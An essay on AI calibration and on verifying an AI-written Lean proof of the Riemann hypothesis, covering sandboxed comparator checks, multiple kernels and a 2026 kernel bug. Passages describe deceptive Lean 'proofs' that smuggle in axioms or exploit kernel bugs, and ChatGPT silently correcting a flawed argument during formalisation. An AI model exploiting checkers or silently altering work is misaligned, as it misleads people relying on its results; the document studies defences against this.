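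A mechanism can work even if nobody understands it. Experimenters can test the effect of a drug that blocks an enzyme, for example, without being able to follow the chemistry. Following the chemistry is a matter of intelligibility, which Buckner treats as only one of several qualities of a good explanation, along with precision, factual accuracy and fit with background theory. He suggests that gains in these other qualities could make up for a loss of intelligibility, so a pattern nobody can grasp might still explain something if scientists could use it to change what happens.

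## Whether measured accuracy and confidence carry over to new problems

Scientists can measure how often an AI system is right without following its reasoning, by checking whether its predictions come true. Many systems also give a confidence level for each answer. This may be more useful than an overall success rate, because a doctor with one puzzling scan needs to know whether to believe the system's answer about that scan. However, scientists can test accuracy and confidence levels only on problems whose answers they can check, and they then rely on both when they can't check the answer.

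### Measuring confidence

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In symbols, for every confidence level p that the system uses,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

A calibrated system is right in 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. This partly solves the generality problem. Users who don't know which past cases resemble the present one can judge the system's answer by the past cases in which it was equally confident.

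Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. It gives 500 answers at 90% confidence, of which 400 are right, and 500 at 60% confidence, of which 300 are right. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

(500/1,000) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (500/1,000) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

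The *Brier score* looks at answers one at a time. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

(400 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.9² + 300 × 0.4² + 200 × 0.6²) / 1,000 = 0.205

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibration error depends on how researchers group the answers. If a system gave equal numbers of answers at 90% and 60% confidence, and got 80% of the first set and 70% of the second right, each set would be off by 10 points. Combined into one group, the answers would have an average confidence of 75%, an accuracy of 75% and a calibration error of zero.

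Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 answers were right, so a system that stated 70% confidence for every answer would have no calibration error, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The last column of the table gives the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

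| Confidence stated for the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 80% and 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The Brier score ranks the uninformative system last. It also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the system states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. But Brier scores are comparable only between systems that answered the same questions. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average, which is better than all three systems in the table, even though those systems are right 70% of the time.

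### AlphaFold's confidence in its own structures

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted protein a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely the distances between that part of the protein and its surroundings would match a measured structure. The score is a predicted degree of match rather than a probability of being right, but researchers can test it in much the same way, by comparing it with the actual match. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind did this for 10,795 protein chains in their 2021 paper on AlphaFold2. The best-fitting line was almost exactly that of a calibrated score, and a predicted 90 corresponded to an actual match of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so scores for individual proteins could still be some way off.

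Users can easily misread these scores. A pLDDT score measures confidence in local structure, so AlphaFold may score highly on two rigid parts of a protein joined by a flexible link and still put them at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of that kind of error, but users have to know to check it. Some proteins also change shape. The protein 4E-BP2 is largely floppy on its own but forms a helix when it binds to its partner. AlphaFold predicts the helix with high confidence, which is correct for the bound protein but misleading for anyone studying the free one.

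Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions with 102 electron density maps from crystals, which show where the atoms are. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the structures laboratories had deposited. Some parts that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence clearly disagreed with the measurements. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

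All these tests used proteins whose structures researchers had been able to measure. Zakharova argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that standard validation cannot establish AlphaFold's reliability on unknown structures. That seems too strong, since laboratories later determine some of those structures and can compare them with the predictions. But proteins that form good crystals are not a random sample, and biologists most need predictions for the proteins that are hard to measure.

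Zakharova also compares trusting a prediction only because of a success rate to believing that a lottery ticket will lose. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that a particular ticket will lose. She may be right about knowledge, but good odds are enough for a biologist choosing which of 20 proteins to study first. Computational reliabilists ask for little more than that, as long as the odds apply to those 20 proteins.

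### Language models on hard questions

Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, and on easy questions the best models' stated confidence closely matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of simple questions about charts. Its average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time.

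The results are different for expert questions. The 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam come from nearly 1,000 specialists, and its makers measure calibration with a version of the error above that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time with an error of 89 points, and GPT-5 was right 25.3% of the time with an error of 50. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate entry is now at 54.8% with an error of 39. The next two have nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. That difference in error matters most to a scientist deciding which answers to believe, and comparing the two by accuracy alone would miss it.

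The exam probably exaggerates the problem, at least for older models. Its makers rejected questions that leading models could answer, which favored questions that models get confidently wrong. One person wrote the mixed questions of ConfidenceBench without consulting a model. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser's 0.1875.

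Difficulty seems to have a separate effect on how well confidence matches accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using preregistered analyses. The models' average stated confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%, but they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so when accuracy drops sharply, confidence drops less.

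To isolate this effect, the researchers asked the models to guess how long a person of a given sex and age would live, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the true chances. For the 1-year range, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length did far better overall, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models, and their overconfidence grew much less with difficulty, so the pattern isn't inevitable. But life tables are familiar material, and a model that does well on them may not do as well on an open research question.

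### Why tests reward guessing

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. If developers select models by these scores, they will tend to choose models that guess confidently.

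Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Some tests now have a rule of this sort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise refusals, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% must have been wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the rest. The test also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest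 rate. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question, but this is about as unhelpful as stating 70% confidence every time.

Better scoring would remove one incentive for models to present guesses as confident answers, but it gives a model no information about how likely its answers are to be right on a kind of problem that no test has covered.

### A guarantee that needs no trust in the model

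Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, calculates a margin of error from a system's past mistakes rather than from the confidence it reports. Suppose an AI system predicts the melting points of new materials, and a laboratory wants a range that contains the true value 90% of the time. The laboratory measures the melting points of 99 materials that were not in the system's training data and ranks the system's errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12 degrees, the laboratory reports every new prediction as plus or minus 12 degrees.

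This works because, if the new material is the same sort of case as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (leaving ties aside). Its error is no bigger than the 90th smallest of the original 99 exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, and the chance of that is 90/100. In general, with n test cases and a target of 1 − α, the laboratory takes the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

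The argument applies however the system works, though a bad system gets a wide margin. It does require the 100 cases to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they might have come is equally likely, so nothing marks out the new case as the last one. If the laboratory tested ordinary alloys and then asks about an exotic ceramic, the guarantee no longer applies, and the new error could easily be the largest of the 100.

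The 90% is also an average. Suppose 80% of the test materials are easy and 20% are hard, and the range contains the true value for 97% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones. The overall figure is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, but for a researcher who works only on hard materials, the range contains the true value only 62% of the time.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. The method lets a model answer only when its uncertainty is below a cut-off, which is set to keep the error rate within a limit. When they moderately changed the mix of questions, the error rate went over the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using separate cut-offs for different topics and levels of difficulty solved this problem on one test for two of the three small models, but the share of questions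 those two answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, some of the models answered no questions at all, which avoids errors but doesn't help someone with a hard question.

### From old problems to new ones

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which scientists tested a system and those on which they use it. Some shift is almost unavoidable here, because the answers that people can check tend to be ones they already have or could get fairly easily, while the answers they most want from AI are often ones they don't have and can't easily get. Queloz and Beckmann want to look inside the model because of this gap. They argue that only something that persists from one case to the next can justify trust in a new one. Whether a system's record carries over is also partly an empirical question, which researchers have tested by calibrating systems on one kind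 of problem and trying them on another.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues showing that calibration gets worse when new data differ from the training data, even when a model keeps some of its accuracy. Users may then see a system performing reasonably well and not realise that its confidence is no longer a good guide to whether it is right. The paper also cites a finding that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration.

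Corrections for overconfidence can also fail to transfer. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a correction learned on easier mathematics problems helped on harder ones, but one learned on the harder problems generally made confidence worse on the easier ones. Even a correction that helps on harder problems may be too small if it was fitted to problems the model seldom gets wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The gains from mathematics partly carried over to science questions and trivia, though the stated confidence still differed from the true accuracy.

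A method for estimating confidence can still perform well on new problems after losing its formal guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) bases confidence on agreement between answers, and notes that its guarantee no longer holds when new problems differ from those used for calibration. When the researchers calibrated the method on some languages and tested it on others, its calibration error was still only 0.08, compared with 0.14 for confidence based on the probabilities the model gave to its words. They needed the correct answers to find this out.

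Even an ordinary shift can reduce accuracy. Sánchez also gave six leading models financial questions, first with only the documents they needed and then with those documents buried among irrelevant ones. All six became less accurate, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. The number of linked look-ups a question needed mattered more. With the documents buried, the models correctly answered 92–100% of questions that needed two look-ups, but only 38–71% of those that needed five. Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. The test had just 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that some conclusions depended on how strictly it marked.

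The closest thing to a direct test on new problems comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis. The model had to think it had at least a 50% chance of settling each one, and to state that chance. The researchers removed 13 conjectures, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the statement was unclear. The model then worked on the other 87 for up to three weeks.

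| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, but it solved nine. That is an impressive number for open conjectures, but the forecasts were far too high. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 from stating the true success rate of 10.3%. The area under the curve was 0.714, however, so the forecasts were somewhat useful for identifying the more promising problems. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more included four of the nine that the model solved.

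The model made these forecasts before starting work, and a model may be better at judging a finished answer. The model also chose the problems, and choosing problems that look easy brings in many that are harder than they look. The nine successes were not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues say that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof, an error many mathematicians would recognize.

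In laboratory science, models' confidence did not even rank their answers by accuracy. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025 so that they could not have been in the models' training data. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. Experts were right about 80% of the time when they thought an outcome was easy to predict without running the experiment, and about 5% when they thought it was hard. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the experts' predictions were far more useful than those of a model with the same average accuracy, because the experts could tell which of their own predictions were unreliable.

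### When several models agree

If nobody can check an answer, a natural response is to ask another model. How much its agreement adds depends on how often the two are wrong together. The table extends the earlier example of two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions:

| When one model is wrong, how often the other is too | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
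|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 98% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Current models are far from the top row. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

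*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, but by more than half when it is 0.2. The correlation somewhat overstates the problem, because forecasters who all sensibly say 50% about a coin toss will all be off by the same amount. This doesn't explain the legal results, because those questions had right answers to find.

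*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement between models from the same company, but their errors are still not independent.

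Shared training data is an obvious possible cause when systems make the same errors, but errors can coincide without it. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on a method then popular in safety engineering, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the answer. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

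The programmers had not copied one another. Some inputs were simply harder to handle, and different people went wrong on the same ones, sometimes through different mistakes. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 why this is enough. Let θ be the chance that a program fails on a given input. If two programs are written separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ², and the average over all inputs is

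average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the chance that both programs fail if their failures are independent, and the second is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others. If θ is 1% everywhere, two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If θ is 10% on a tenth of the inputs and zero on the rest, each program still fails 1% of the time, but they fail together once in 1,000 inputs.

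AI models share errors for this reason, in addition to any they share because of similar training. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence on hard problems, where people are most likely to look for it. Disagreement is more useful, because if two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Even in the second row of the table, where the second model shares half of the first model's errors, disagreement exposes the other half.

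### A result that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether confidence carries over to new problems by having one fixed version of a system answer many open questions, and publishing its answers and confidence levels before anyone knows the correct answers. They would rank the questions beforehand by how far they go beyond the earlier tests. Later they would check a random sample of the answers, including ones that take a lot of work to check, because the questions whose answers take the least work to check are probably also the easiest. About 100 checks at each level of difficulty would usually be enough to tell an accuracy of 90% from one of 80%.

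If answers given at 90% confidence were still right about 90% of the time at every level of difficulty, scientists would have good reason to rely on the system's confidence somewhat beyond the hardest level tested. If accuracy fell steadily from level to level, they could at least estimate how much to lower the stated confidence on harder problems. A sudden drop would be the worst result, because another could occur just past the hardest level tested. Khaitan and colleagues' study has a similar design, but it covers one model in one branch of mathematics, on problems that the model chose. Scientists would also need to repeat the test for each new version of a system, and the test could never include questions whose answers nobody will be able to check.

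Such a test would be easiest to run in mathematics, where a proof checker can grade an answer to an open problem without waiting for an experiment or a referee. But if the checker accepts the proof of an answer, mathematicians no longer need the system's confidence to judge whether the answer is right.

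## What machine checking established about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians tried this in November 2026 on the most famous open problem in their field. The Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are spread out, is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that all those other points have real part ½.

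On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes a release with no paper, only a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

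### What a kernel does

A formal proof derives every step from the foundations of mathematics using the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the software that helps write the proof produces one enormous expression, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks whether that expression is a proof. Most of the software can therefore contain many mistakes without making the check less reliable.

Each of the kernel's rules is fairly simple. Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose the expression applies a proof of "if n is even, then n² is even" to a proof that 6 is even. The kernel works out what the second proof establishes, checks that this matches the condition "n is even", and accepts the result as a proof that 36 is even. If the second proof established that 7 is odd instead, the kernel would reject the expression. The kernel applies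 the same rules wherever the expression came from.

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales reports that formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. At that pace, 17 million lines would take 680 work-years. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's output, because AI tends to write long-winded code. Hales mentions another sphere-packing proof, this one written by AI, that people cut from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

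The Kepler project also started from a proof that people had written and largely understood, and that referees had spent years reviewing, whereas in Alpöge's case there was only the code to review.

### Reading the statement

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, which *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes. Does the theorem written in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it displays the one it proves? Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

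Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In Buzzard's example, a plausible attempt to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a false statement can be well formed.

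This slip would waste people's time but not mislead them, since a sound kernel would reject every attempted proof of the false statement. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be worse. If someone fixed the problem with zeros but accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would follow from Fermat's own argument for n = 4. Lean would accept the proof, and somebody might announce that they had proved the whole theorem.

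A Lean expert can usually spot such things, but some statements are very long. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

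The Riemann hypothesis is far easier to state. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints in full. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Counting 0 as a natural number, which breaks Buzzard's version of Fermat, causes no problem here, because n = 0 gives −2, the first excluded point. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there and the definition excludes that point.

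A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, but experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and the prover could not choose the statement it had to prove.

### Compiling and comparing

Successful compilation can't be taken for granted with code of this size. In 2026, when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

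Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error. He also compared his 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official ones, since a doctored copy could have defined the Riemann hypothesis as an easier statement. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had written the proof, which would be a concern if he had been the only one checking. But by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

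Buzzard's third question arises because Lean code can display one theorem and prove another. An author can redefine notation, leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", or add the missing part as an axiom. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated the problem in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean accepted the very short "proof" but listed an extra axiom among those it relied on. The axiom came from a shortcut that makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

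The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as one object. Ordinary mathematics uses all three ideas constantly.

Checking an axiom list isn't enough against a really deceptive proof, because Lean source code is a program and can interfere with the machine that compiles it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for such cases. Somebody first writes the intended statement in a separate file, the challenge, on a machine they trust. Comparator then does the rest:

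1. It builds the untrusted code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the finished proof as inert data, which can't run anything.
3. Outside the sandbox, it replays the exported proof through the kernel.
4. It checks that the theorem proved is the one in the challenge and that no unapproved axioms have crept in.

For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independently written tool both confirmed that the statements in the challenge matched those in the proof. The five statements were the Riemann hypothesis itself and four theorems on the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Press reports often called the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but Maier points out that many mathematicians use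 that name for a claim about much broader families of functions.

A pass from comparator still depends on the kernel being correct, which raises Buzzard's fourth question. Volunteers addressed it by checking the proof with several kernels. The table gives Sutherland's results as of the evening of the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 |
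| nanoda, written in the language Rust | Accepted the whole exported proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, after a higher step limit for five of them |
| con-leche, written in Lean with a proof that it is sound | Accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over 3 minutes |

The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel was still running on the full export the next morning. The delay mattered little because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately. By 26 November, Rubinstein (2026) had reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels in a complete comparator run accepted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five statements.

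### The kernel bug of summer 2026

People had a recent reason to worry about kernels. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, which is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof". Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

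Lean lets users define new types of object, and a definition may refer to itself inside another type. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Some types have a parameter that does not appear in their contents. The auxiliary type omitted such parameters, so the kernel never checked them. Kumar's proof had an invalid expression in one of these parameters. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

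Nanoda had accepted the disproof too. It did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the invalid expression through. The two bugs were found so close together that people wondered whether the AI had read the report about nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had read the report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code.

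Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, saw little value in checking a proof with additional independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

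He seems to have been too pessimistic. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was looking for bugs, so these don't quite meet Paulson's challenge to name a wrong proof that a second checker stopped. They do show that the second kernel has different weaknesses from the first. But nobody can say how different, and separately written programs can fail on the same hard inputs, as Knight and Leveson's missile programs did.

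The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes in September for three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof on version 4.33.1, which has the July fix but predates that release. According to Maier, some of the proof's code also skips Lean's usual front-end checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. Compiling the code in Lean was therefore not enough by itself, and the checks by other kernels mattered a good deal.

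### A checker with its own proof

Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) thinking that the real fix was a checker that came with a proof of its own soundness. He tried one design, gave it up because it was too slow, and ended up with con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its soundness proof under his supervision.

The soundness theorem establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all the accepted definitions and theorems can be read as true statements about sets. "False" is not true of any sets, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out programming errors like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It also rules out the deeper problem that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even if implemented perfectly.

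Adding another ordinary kernel makes a shared bug less likely by some unknown amount. A soundness proof covers every possible input, so it protects much better against an attacker who may be cleverer than the people who wrote the checker.

The proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians will mind (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's compiler might also introduce an error when it turns con-leche into an executable program. To guard against this, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

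The checking is also partly circular, because Claude wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the program that checked it (con-leche), and the proof that con-leche is sound. Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof, and if that proof exploited a kernel bug, con-leche's guarantee would be worthless. Nobody has found any sign of this, and Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Nanoda and lean4lean also provide some protection, because their verdicts don't depend on con-leche being sound.

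### When the Lean code proves something else

The Riemann release had one main theorem, which many experts were eager to check. OpenAI's release of 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, had hundreds of results and far fewer people to check each one.

Published counts of these results differ, mostly because people counted different things. Buzzard counts 722 papers, around 45% of which (about 325) have some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, 42% of which (about 156) have a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI grouped its papers into families of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), for example, lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science in 40 families. At roughly two papers per family, the 722 papers and the 372 results are the same collection. Buzzard also refers to 290 theorems with Lean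 code, which is harder to reconcile with his 45%. Perhaps some papers share a theorem.

Of those 290, around 38 (about 13%) have Lean code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code for these papers covered their main theorems, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the formalisations were finished. Still, a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume, wrongly, that its main theorem had been checked. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not run all his tests on many of the papers, though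 he had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and by 10 October it had repaired 14 other proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable, because more than half of the papers had none and all three withdrawals came from the same kind of error.

### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

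A Lean proof can also establish exactly the right theorem without supporting the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example with p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The written argument claims that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are nonnegative. But the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it corrected the factorisation without saying so and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed might have believed that the original argument was sound.

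They found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma concerns an equation whose solution is a function on a two-dimensional surface. In the written proof, the lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function F that appears in the equation, while the Lean version needs m + 5.

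The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break F into waves with frequencies k. Ignoring constants, solving the equation can multiply a wave by as much as |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Altogether, a wave in the solution has a size of at most

|k| × |k|ᵐ × 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³

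In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite if the power is greater than 2, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses the power 4, which also works but requires one more derivative of F, so its lemma is weaker than the written one. The two versions also use substantially different methods to bound the effect of pressure in a later step, and they reach different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof doesn't use the stronger lemma, so the theorem evidently doesn't need it. But a mathematician who cites that lemma from the written proof in new work is relying on an argument that no kernel has checked.

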